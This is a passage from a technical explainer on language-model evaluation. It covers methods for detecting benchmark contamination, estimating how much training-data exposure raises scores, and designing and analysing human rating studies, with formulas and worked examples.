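where *M* is the set of the K% of tokens in the text *x* with the lowest probabilities. For a question of ten tokens and K = 20, it is the average over two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.3. If the model has memorised the question and gives them 0.5 and 0.6, the score is −0.6.

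Detecting test questions in training data works poorly in practice. Lau and colleagues tested several detectors on 11 models with known training data, scoring whole datasets instead of single items.

| Detector | AUROC | Hit rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.585 | 12.0% |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.599 | 13.4% |
| Log-probability adjusted for compressibility | 0.759 | 14.7% |
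| CoDeC | 0.961 | 69.8% |

The adjusted version accounts for how predictable a text is by measuring how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. CoDeC compares the model's log-probability for an item with and without another item from the same dataset placed before it. The added item usually raises the log-probability of unfamiliar text, but it has little effect on memorised text and can even lower its log-probability. The score is the share of items whose log-probability falls when the other item is added.

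CoDeC got its excellent result on datasets that differed in other ways besides whether the model had been trained on them. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) gave it a harder test, using four parts of the Pile, a public training corpus. Each part was divided into text that the Pythia models had been trained on and similar text held back from them. CoDeC flagged the held-back text every time. A high score may therefore mean only that the model was trained on similar text.

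The same team tested LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several probability-based scores to check whether a model is more likely to have trained on a suspect dataset than on a comparison set known to be absent from its training data. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile. On OLMo 2, another model with public training data, it correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K, but it also flagged those of MMLU and of DROP, which OLMo 2 had not trained on. It was right in 12 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases and CoDeC in 9, while answering "not trained on" every time would have been right in 15. Across all their tests of three detectors on 25 models, Zarzecki and colleagues counted 201 correct results out of 335.

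The ordering test of Oren and colleagues (2024) needs no comparison set. A benchmark file lists its items in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to give it a higher probability than any other. The evaluator joins the items into one long text, records its log-probability, and repeats this with the items shuffled. With *m* shuffles, of which *b* are at least as probable as the published order, the p-value is

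*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *m*).

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, *p* = 0.01. An evaluator who reports contamination only when *p* is at most 0.05 will flag a clean model no more than 5% of the time, however predictable the questions are.

This guarantee fails if the makers sorted the items, for example by topic or difficulty, because a model that never saw the items may then also assign a higher probability to the published order. The test also doesn't identify which items the model saw, and it will miss items that reached the training data one at a time, for example through a forum.

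### Detectors that need only outputs

Many companies reveal few or no token probabilities, so evaluators often have only the text that a model writes. In a completion test, they give the model the start of an item and check whether it continues word for word. Lau and colleagues used the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how much of the next 50 the model reproduced exactly, which gave an AUROC of 0.73. A model that reproduces a long and distinctive item was almost certainly trained on it. Failure to reproduce an item is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models rarely memorise text that appeared only once in their training data. OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified used a more persistent version of this test, in which GPT-5 questioned other models over several turns.

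Recall prompts ask for a detail that a model could hardly work out without having seen it. In TS-Guessing, the evaluator hides one of the wrong options of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Nothing in the question determines the wording of a wrong option, so an exact answer suggests that the model memorized it. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tried this on four small models fine-tuned on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions. The models scored higher on the English originals after fine-tuning but recovered few of the hidden options. Min-K%++, a successor to Min-K% Prob, did no better, with AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.44. Both detectors look for traces of the English wording, but the models had learned the Arabic wording.

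The Data Contamination Quiz tests whether a model can recognise an item rather than recite it. Another model writes four variants of the item by replacing some words with synonyms, and the tested model has to pick the original from the five versions, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran the quiz on seven models. Average recognition was 32.6% for PAWS-X, an older test of paraphrase detection, and 30.9% for MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems. For six other datasets it was between 14.7% and 21.7%, which is about chance.

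Small changes to the quiz can shift these figures a lot. The prompt names the dataset, and when Uppadhyay and colleagues changed that name but kept the same 100 questions, recognition changed by 1 point for one model and 23 points for another. The variants also have to be equally good in every language. If a language's variants are nearly identical to the original, even a model that has seen the item can't pick it out, and that language will seem uncontaminated.

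They also used STAMP, which tests whether a model does better on the published wording of a dataset than on nine paraphrases. It flagged 67.9% of the model-language combinations for PAWS-X, but at most 4.3% for any of five newer datasets. At their significance threshold of 0.05, the test would flag about 5% of clean combinations by chance, so the newer datasets show no sign of contamination. On Flores, a translation benchmark, STAMP flagged 1.2% of combinations, whereas earlier studies using overlap and similar methods had flagged all seven models they examined. These results need not conflict, since a model can have seen a text without doing better on it.

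Lau and colleagues' own detector adapts the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. It has the model predict the next token at 16 places in a document, with and without extracts from three similar documents in front. In one patent that the model had trained on, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and made 11 worse. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and made 1 worse. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse, which was 85% for the first patent and 9% for the newer one. On the 11 models with known training data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.952 and detected 89.3% of the datasets the models had trained on, at a 5% false-positive rate.

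It was much less informative on five commercial models. The two Claude models usually replied in conversation instead of continuing the text, so their results were unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as texts from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the recent texts on any of the five. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar prose and standard benchmarks so well that few predictions are left to change.

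### Why seen and unseen items are hard to separate

A detector works best when the model saw an item many times and the text is otherwise hard to predict. Benchmark items in pretraining data often meet neither condition. A model may see most of its trillions of training tokens only once, so any one question leaves a faint trace. It has also read thousands of similar questions, which makes new ones easy to predict. An item that was never in the corpus may share most of its phrases with documents that were, which blurs the line between seen and unseen. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, cite evidence that signals based on token probabilities may become much less informative at this scale. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that later training can also weaken the signals that detectors use.

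Combining weak evidence from many items helps detect test questions in training data, but benchmarks are small. Zarzecki and colleagues tested Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, a detector that trains a text generator to produce its own comparison set. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents to learn from, and in 23 with nearly all of the available text.

If the seen texts are old and the unseen ones new, a detector may score well by picking up on their topic or style rather than the model's memory of them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, recommend trying to separate the two groups with a program that reads only the texts, without using the model. In one of their own experiments, which drew the groups from different corpora, such a program reached an AUROC of 0.95, so a detector's success on those texts would not be evidence that the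 model remembered them. Lau and colleagues used newer texts as their unseen group and acknowledge that this may have affected their results.

### What a negative result means

If a detector finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the test may have been too weak. Shihab and colleagues offer a way to tell how weak. Let *e* be the difference between the detector's average score on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. For a test on *m* items with a 5% false-positive rate, the smallest share of seen items that it has an 80% chance of detecting is about

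α = 2.486/(*e*√*m*).

With *e* = 0.5 and 400 items, α is 25%. A negative result would then be evidence against the model having seen half of the benchmark, but little evidence against it having seen 10%. Halving α requires four times as many items.

The formula also underestimates the sample size needed. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes for nine experiments that had passed their validity check, and in all nine the chance of detection was below the intended 80%. The sample they needed was typically about 1.7 times as large. Simulating the actual test on items of known status gave much better sample sizes. For a closed model, though, outsiders generally have no such items, so they can't estimate *e*.

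Ulurmak and Kurban therefore advise reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the evaluator's access, not as evidence that the training data was clean. In the example, an evaluator could write that a probability-based detector found no sign of exposure in 400 items, and that it would probably have missed exposure of less than a quarter of them. The statement would cover only the kind of exposure the detector can pick up, and only the version of the model tested, since the next version may train on a newer copy of the web.

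A developer can do better by searching its own training data and publishing what it finds, but few do. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 recent model releases and found that only 3 reported any contamination testing.

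## Measuring how far contamination raised a score

Finding a test problem in a model's training data doesn't show that it raised the model's score. Even if the baker's problem appears there word for word, with its answer, the model may have solved it by arithmetic and would have got the point anyway. Or the page may have come up only once, early in training, and had no lasting effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a coding task on which the model's patch contained the exact helper functions of the reference solution. The model had probably seen that solution but may not have needed it, because it had derived, built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the reference.

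To define the effect of exposure, let *Y*(1) be 1 if the model answers an item correctly after training that included the item, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Y*(0) be the same for a model whose training differed only in leaving the item out. The effect on a set of items is the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). With one finished model, an evaluator sees only one of the two values for each item, so the usual substitute is to compare flagged items (*F*) with unflagged ones (*U*). But that difference has two parts:

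mean<sub>*F*</sub> *Y*(1) − mean<sub>*U*</sub> *Y*(0) = [mean<sub>*F*</sub> *Y*(1) − mean<sub>*F*</sub> *Y*(0)] + [mean<sub>*F*</sub> *Y*(0) − mean<sub>*U*</sub> *Y*(0)].

The first bracket is the effect of exposure on the flagged items. The second is how much easier those items would have been without exposure. Suppose a model scores 90% on the flagged items and 80% on the others, and would have scored 88% on the flagged items without exposure. Contamination then accounts for 2 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 8 arise because the flagged items are easier.

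Flagged items are often easier than unflagged ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for equivalents of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. They were more likely to find equivalents for easier problems.

### Re-scoring without the flagged items

The estimated performance gain (EPG) is a model's score on all items minus its score on the clean ones. OpenAI calculated this difference for GPT-3. If a share *f* of the items is flagged, the EPG equals *f* times the accuracy on flagged items minus the accuracy on clean items, that is, *f* × (flagged accuracy − clean accuracy). Later developers mostly reported small gains for their own models, and sometimes negative ones.

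Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argue that inaccurate flagging of contaminated items hid much of contamination's effect on scores. The estimated performance gain (EPG) shrinks when a metric flags items that didn't help the model, which dilutes the flagged group, or misses items that did, which leaves them in the clean group. With their method, ConTAM, they therefore judge a contamination metric by whether models do better on the items it flags.

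The metric gives each item a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of its tokens that match a passage in the training data. The evaluator then tries many thresholds and calculates for each one

*z* = EPG / (σ/√*N*),

where *N* is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark. Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 items and 65% on the 500 below the threshold. The EPG is 5 points, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458, and the standard error is 0.458/√500, or 2.0 points. That makes *z* about 2.4, enough to count as significant by the usual standard. The evaluator keeps the threshold with the highest *z*.

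Singh and colleagues compared four contamination metrics on 13 benchmarks and seven older models, four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from Pythia. The best metric counted only the longest match in each item. With this metric, 54 of the 91 pairs of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 for the other metrics. Adding up all the matches gives high contamination scores to items made of stock fragments from unrelated documents, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in a word problem. Requiring matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, missed items on which the models did better.

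For the largest Llama model, the EPG was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It was at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. These figures are much larger than the gains developers had reported, but they are still differences between groups of items, so they include the second bracket of the equation. A metric that flagged easy items would also score well under ConTAM, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Picking the best of many thresholds also favours differences that arose by chance.

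An example from Singh and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether contamination helped a model on a single item. A GSM8K problem asks about the wheels on 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest passage in the training data contained only "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved it and the two smaller ones didn't. The researchers think such a match is unlikely to be a false alarm. But larger models solve more word problems in general, so the same pattern could appear even if the match didn't help.

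ConTAM also fails when nearly every item is flagged, because too few clean items remain for a comparison. It also treats exposure without a gain as a false alarm. On GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP, the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items for the Pythia models, with no significant gain. Those models may well have seen the items but been too small to benefit from them.

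### Anthropic's memorisation thresholds

Anthropic applied a similar idea to three versions of SWE-bench, but looked for memorisation in the models' answers instead of matches in the training data. A Claude model compared every patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that it was memorised. The Claude model looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions existed, and was instructed to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged long comments copied word for word.

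Anthropic removed a task for all the compared models if any attempt by any of them exceeded the threshold. It re-scored the models on the remaining tasks and repeated this across the full range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead on all tasks |
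|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

Even on the benchmark where the lead was smallest, it was still at least 6 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement and cited similar gains on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data.

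Trying every threshold protects against a convenient choice of cutoff, but it doesn't reveal memorisation that the detector misses at every threshold. A model could recall which function to change but write the fix in its own way, so its patch would look original. The analysis is therefore better evidence about copied patches than about this kind of partial recall.

As Anthropic relaxed the filter and put flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Claude Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged tasks were apparently harder for the older models, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with the new model having memorised some of them. This difference in difficulty is the opposite of the one on CodeForces, so an evaluator can't assume that flagged items are easy.

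### Rewriting the items

Another option is to change each item so that the memorised answer is wrong but the difficulty is about the same, then see whether the score drops. In the baker's problem, the baker could sell 25 rolls instead of 30, so a model that recites 18 will fail.

Anthropic checked how far contamination had raised scores on CharXiv Reasoning, a test on scientific charts, after finding most of the test's questions and answers in the training data. It altered 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest series in a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much.

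That is good evidence against a large effect. But higher scores on the new items suggest that they were slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memorising the old ones. Chance also affects the comparison, since a score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of 3 points. Testing a model known to have had no exposure to the old items would show how much easier the new ones were, but such a model is hard to find for a public benchmark.

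This isn't possible for some benchmarks. Anthropic found that its training data contained many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test that draws on university exams and textbooks. It could make equivalent variants for only a few of the questions, and it left the benchmark out of the system card.

### Training on the test on purpose

Researchers who control the training can measure both *Y*(1) and *Y*(0). Schaeffer and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, using a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Accuracy stayed near that of the clean models with up to 10 copies, but jumped to nearly its maximum at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data.

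A single copy did affect the token probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolated from their clean models to estimate the lowest loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) that clean training could reach on the MATH solutions with unlimited computing power. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a lower loss than that. A detector based on token probabilities could therefore correctly report exposure in a model whose score had barely changed.

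They then tested the models on two altered versions of MATH, one with only the wording changed and one with only the numbers changed. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the level of the clean models, even for models trained on 316 copies. The models had memorized the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

Models also recite memorised answers less reliably as the answers get longer. They usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. If a model continues a memorised solution correctly with probability 0.99 at each token, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, and by about 2 in lightly contaminated ones. The same model can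 therefore show a large gain from contamination or almost none, depending on how the evaluator samples its answers.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can rise after much less exposure. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven such tests into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They divided the questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks, left one group out of the training data and repeated each of the others a different number of times. This design avoids the difference in difficulty that distorts comparisons of flagged and unflagged items.

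| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the small model and nearly 16 for the large one. A model can get a multiple-choice item right by giving the correct option a slightly higher probability than the others, so even weak memorization can raise its score.

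### Forgetting

The models in that table had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. Developers now often train for much longer, and the extra data can erase the effect of contamination. Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training on fresh text. After another 12.5 billion tokens, or about 100 per parameter, even the questions inserted 144 times gave no advantage.

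They found the same tendency in OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, and some other researchers expose models to benchmarks at the very end of training, which leaves no time for the gain to fade.

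Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update at step *t*₁ that directly survives at step *t*₂ is

*w* = ∏<sub>*i* = *t*₁+1</sub><sup>*t*₂</sup> (1 − γ<sub>*i*</sub>λ),

where γ<sub>*i*</sub> is the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula implies. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They call this a heuristic, because early data also influences everything the model learns afterwards.

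Forgetting depends on training with new text. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, part of the advantage remained. Questions spread evenly through training had a larger effect than questions concentrated near the end, and real contamination can be spread this way if copies of a benchmark are scattered across the web. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread the copies evenly through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Scores rose by about 1 point with 4 copies and 19 points with 144. The similar-sized model in the table, with far less training, gained about 16 and 43 points for the same numbers of copies.

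### Post-training can bring the gap back

Most models go through further training before release, and evaluators who test only the pretrained version can miss the effect of contamination. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens each, once with clean data and once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets included in the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models scored higher than the clean ones at first, but the gap then shrank to almost zero.

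Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' separate training questions, which contained no test items. With almost every model and method, the contaminated version then scored more than 2 points higher, and the largest gap was about 4 points. The contaminated version had therefore retained information from the test items, even though the effect had disappeared from its scores before this extra training.

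The gap meant different things after different types of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, the contaminated models were ahead on GSM8K and MBPP but not on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two related benchmarks they hadn't seen. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they were also ahead on the related benchmarks, though by less. They had apparently learned something more generally useful from the exposure. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so a gap of 2 points could partly reflect random variation between runs.

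Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training questions made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. This result and Kocyigit and Yildirim's can both hold because the studies made different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with a clean model after the same fine-tuning. A contaminated model can lose some of what it memorized and still outperform a clean one. The contamination doses also differed, and Schaeffer and colleagues saw the harm only above 10 copies.

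### LeakScale

LeakScale measures exposure by giving a model facts that it could not work out. Singh built 2,048 families of tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task leaves out one value and offers four candidates. A secret list links a code in the task to the correct candidate. In this format, the baker's problem would say that the baker sold "quantity K7" and offer 10, 20, 30 and 40, without indicating which was correct. A program inserts the model's choice into finished code and runs it on hidden test data.

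Singh fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, by means of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour. For each model and language, adapter A learned the secret links for one half of the families and adapter B those for the other half. Every family therefore has one adapter that saw its link and one that didn't. The effect is the average difference within families:

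τ = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*f*</sub> (accuracy on *f* with the exposed adapter − accuracy on *f* with the unexposed adapter).

Because both terms come from the same task, difficulty cancels out, and so does the general effect of fine-tuning.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
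| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The last two columns come from reworded tasks and from tasks with renamed data fields. All twelve gains were statistically significant. But every version kept the code and the secret link, so a model that had learned the link could still use it whatever the wording. Some gains still halved after the renaming.

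The design isolates the effect of exposure very well, but the tasks are unlike ordinary benchmark items. Without the secret, even a skilled model can't score above 25%, whereas a good model can solve most GSM8K problems unaided. Each family's link also appeared in two forms, 32 times each, at the end of training. The gains of 3 to 11 points show that exposure can raise scores, but they can't be used to correct a model's MMLU score. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the results also don't show how much the gains would vary between training runs.

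### Semantic duplicates

A training example can help a model answer a test item without sharing its words. Spiesberger and colleagues count an example as a semantic duplicate if it poses the same task as the test item or a more general one, or supplies the key idea. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data with embeddings, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Together, the filters that developers normally use would have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

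To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of items from half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about short stories, and tested it on both halves. Fine-tuning on newly written duplicates raised accuracy from 66.0% to as much as 87.5% on the half with duplicates and 87.9% on the other half, a gain of about 22 points. Fine-tuning on texts that had similar embeddings to the MuSR items but were not duplicates made almost no difference.

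This result shows that re-scoring can miss contamination. The training had raised scores on the supposedly clean items just as much, so an evaluator who compared the two halves would have found no gap and might have reported no contamination effect. An EPG near zero can therefore mean either that exposure had no effect or that it raised scores across the whole benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow generalisation if it doesn't extend to related benchmarks. Their evidence that it doesn't extend is weak, because although the score on the related benchmark, True Detective, stayed flat, Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it throughout. The fine-tuning examples also included reasoning written by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the 22 points may come from Olmo 3 imitating its approach. Spiesberger and colleagues had found no duplicates of MuSR in the real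 training data, so the figure shows what such duplicates could do.

Other benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. On MBPP, semantic duplicates added 9 points on the duplicated half and 7 on the other half, and the score on HumanEval rose from 55% to 67%. Because the gains extended beyond the duplicated problems, the model seems to have learned more about programming in general than about the test.

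Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic contamination rate. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and applied this rate to MuSR in three models. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the half of MuSR without duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. The rate is realistic for a single item, but because 125 items were duplicated at once, MuSR problems made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. For Olmo 3, about 6 of the 11 points arose because the clean model's score fell between the fifth and tenth passes.

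### Why the gains sometimes survive rewording

The gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems, but they persisted after rephrasing in LeakScale, and in the MuSR experiment even training on reworded examples could produce them. The number of copies in the training data can't explain this difference alone, since the MATH models were trained on as many as 316 copies.

A model's ability probably influences how contamination affects its score. Without exposure, the small MATH models could solve almost none of the problems, so they could only recite solutions. Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of MuSR, and more examples could improve that skill. The tasks also differ in what a model has to remember. To pass a MATH item by recall, it has to reproduce a whole solution, and rewording the problem may prevent that recall. In LeakScale it needs only the link between a code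 and a value, and in MuSR it can benefit from a method that works for many stories.

The experiments also differ in when the exposure happened. The MATH copies were scattered through pretraining, while in the other two experiments the exposure came during fine-tuning, right before the test. The MuSR examples also included worked reasoning. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

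A steady score on rewritten items is good evidence against recitation, but it doesn't rule out a gain like the one on MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a new model improves on the first benchmark but not the second, it may have become better at that particular test more than at the skill the test is meant to measure.

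## Collecting and analysing human ratings

Re-scoring and rewriting items work only where there is a right answer to check. For open-ended writing, evaluators rely on human ratings. The value of those ratings depends on choices evaluators make before collecting them, most of which are hard to fix later.

### Who rates

Users who rate answers to their own prompts know what they wanted. The best-known source of user ratings is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that began as a Berkeley research project in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The votes are free and cover whatever people ask. But the evaluator controls neither the prompts nor the voters, and some people vote carelessly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns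 since September 2025.

Evaluators can recruit and pay crowd workers online to rate a fixed set of outputs under written instructions. These workers are easy to find in large numbers but often don't know the subject. Experts do, but they are scarce and expensive. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed a few votes and found that rankings based on MT-bench, a set of carefully written prompts with expert ratings, were much more stable than Chatbot Arena's. They credit both the experts and the prompts, so the result doesn't show how much expertise alone matters. Experts also disagree, as METR found when software maintainers turned down patches that had already gone into real projects.

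A badly chosen group of raters may still agree with one another, so the evaluator can't detect the problem by measuring agreement. The evaluator has to give experts a small sample of the same outputs and check whether they reject any that the original raters accepted.

### What raters see and what they answer

Raters need whatever the judgement requires, such as the source text, the earlier conversation or a way to run the code. Someone who sees only a summary can judge whether it reads well, but not whether it matches the article. But showing raters more than they need can distort their ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), a study from the freelance marketplace Upwork, professional writers composed conversations and models proposed the next line. Raters saw the conversation so far, the writer's own next line and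 the model's. They needed the writer's line to judge whether the model's was similar in content and style. However, they also judged whether the model's line was reasonable, and a sensible reply may look worse beside a polished one that takes a different direction.

The usual formats are a rating scale and a choice between two outputs. A paired choice suits small differences, since people can often say which of two texts they prefer even when they can't score either. A scale can also show whether both are bad, which a paired choice can't, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Subasic and colleagues ran two paid pilot studies before settling on their formats. They used five levels for content and three for style, because the pilot participants found five confusing for style. For reasonableness they used a yes or no, because raters tended to see a reply as either reasonable or not and struggled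 to say which of two reasonable replies was more so. Levels that raters hardly use or use inconsistently are a sign that a scale has too many.

Raters also need a written rubric that defines each answer. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue that short definitions leave raters to fill the gaps with their own ideas. Their team at Cisco, which sells AI security products, wrote much longer rubrics, one over 300 lines, with decision rules and worked examples. Four people used them to label 392 conversations. Three of the raters were not unanimous on 23 of every 1,000 conversations for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs. Three language models using the same rubric were not unanimous on 84 per 1,000 in that last category.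 Some raters had assigned a conversation to a neighbouring category instead of applying the rubric they were given. Others flagged alarming language that the rules excluded, such as a death threat with no identifiable target.

Berlin and Swanda's experiment shows that people can label inconsistently even with a detailed rubric. They conclude that such a rubric contains more than a person can keep in mind, but the experiment doesn't establish this because they didn't have people label the same conversations with a short rubric. An evaluator can find the weak passages in a rubric by running a pilot in which two people rate the same few dozen outputs and explain each disagreement.

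### Blinding and random order

Raters who know which company made a model may judge it by its reputation, so evaluators hide the names, but the outputs can still reveal them. Arena uses a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?" and discards the votes on those conversations, which make up less than 4% of the total.

The order in which answers are shown can also bias ratings. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so it added a term for each bias to its scoring formula. A simpler safeguard is to randomise the order and check that the left-hand output wins about half the time. In the Upwork study the human line was always Option A. Nobody told the raters this, but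 each could label up to 2,000 lines, so they had many chances to notice.

Control items show whether raters are paying attention. Subasic and colleagues mixed in random lines, which got the lowest ratings, and reworded versions of the human lines, which got the highest. Raters who pass such a check can tell sense from nonsense, but they may still miss subtle mistakes.

### How many raters and how many items

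For a model's average rating, more items usually help more than more raters per item. Suppose that the quality of the outputs varies with variance *v*, and that different raters' scores for the same output vary with variance *w*. With *n* items and *k* independent ratings of each, the standard error of the average is

√(*v*/*n* + *w*/(*nk*)).

If both variances are 1, 500 ratings give a standard error of 0.11 when five raters score each of 100 items, and 0.06 when one rater scores each of 500 items. But agreement between raters can't be measured with only one rating per item, so a sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most items and two or more for a random subset. The formula also assumes that differences between raters average out. If only three people do all the rating, their strictness affects every score, so each of them should rate the same number of outputs from every model.

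Having several raters label each item helps when every item needs a reliable label, for instance to test an automatic grader. If raters are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes that they all make.

When raters choose between two responses, 400 votes give a win rate with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a 56% win rate from an even split. Distinguishing 51% from an even split takes about 10,000 votes.

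### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each check the same 100 outputs and each pass 90 of them. They agree on 90 outputs.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

An agreement of 90% sounds excellent, but two people who passed 90% of outputs at random would agree on most of them as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

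κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure reflects something real. At least one rater failed 15 of the outputs, and they agreed on only 5 of those. If the purpose was to find bad outputs, these ratings are poor.

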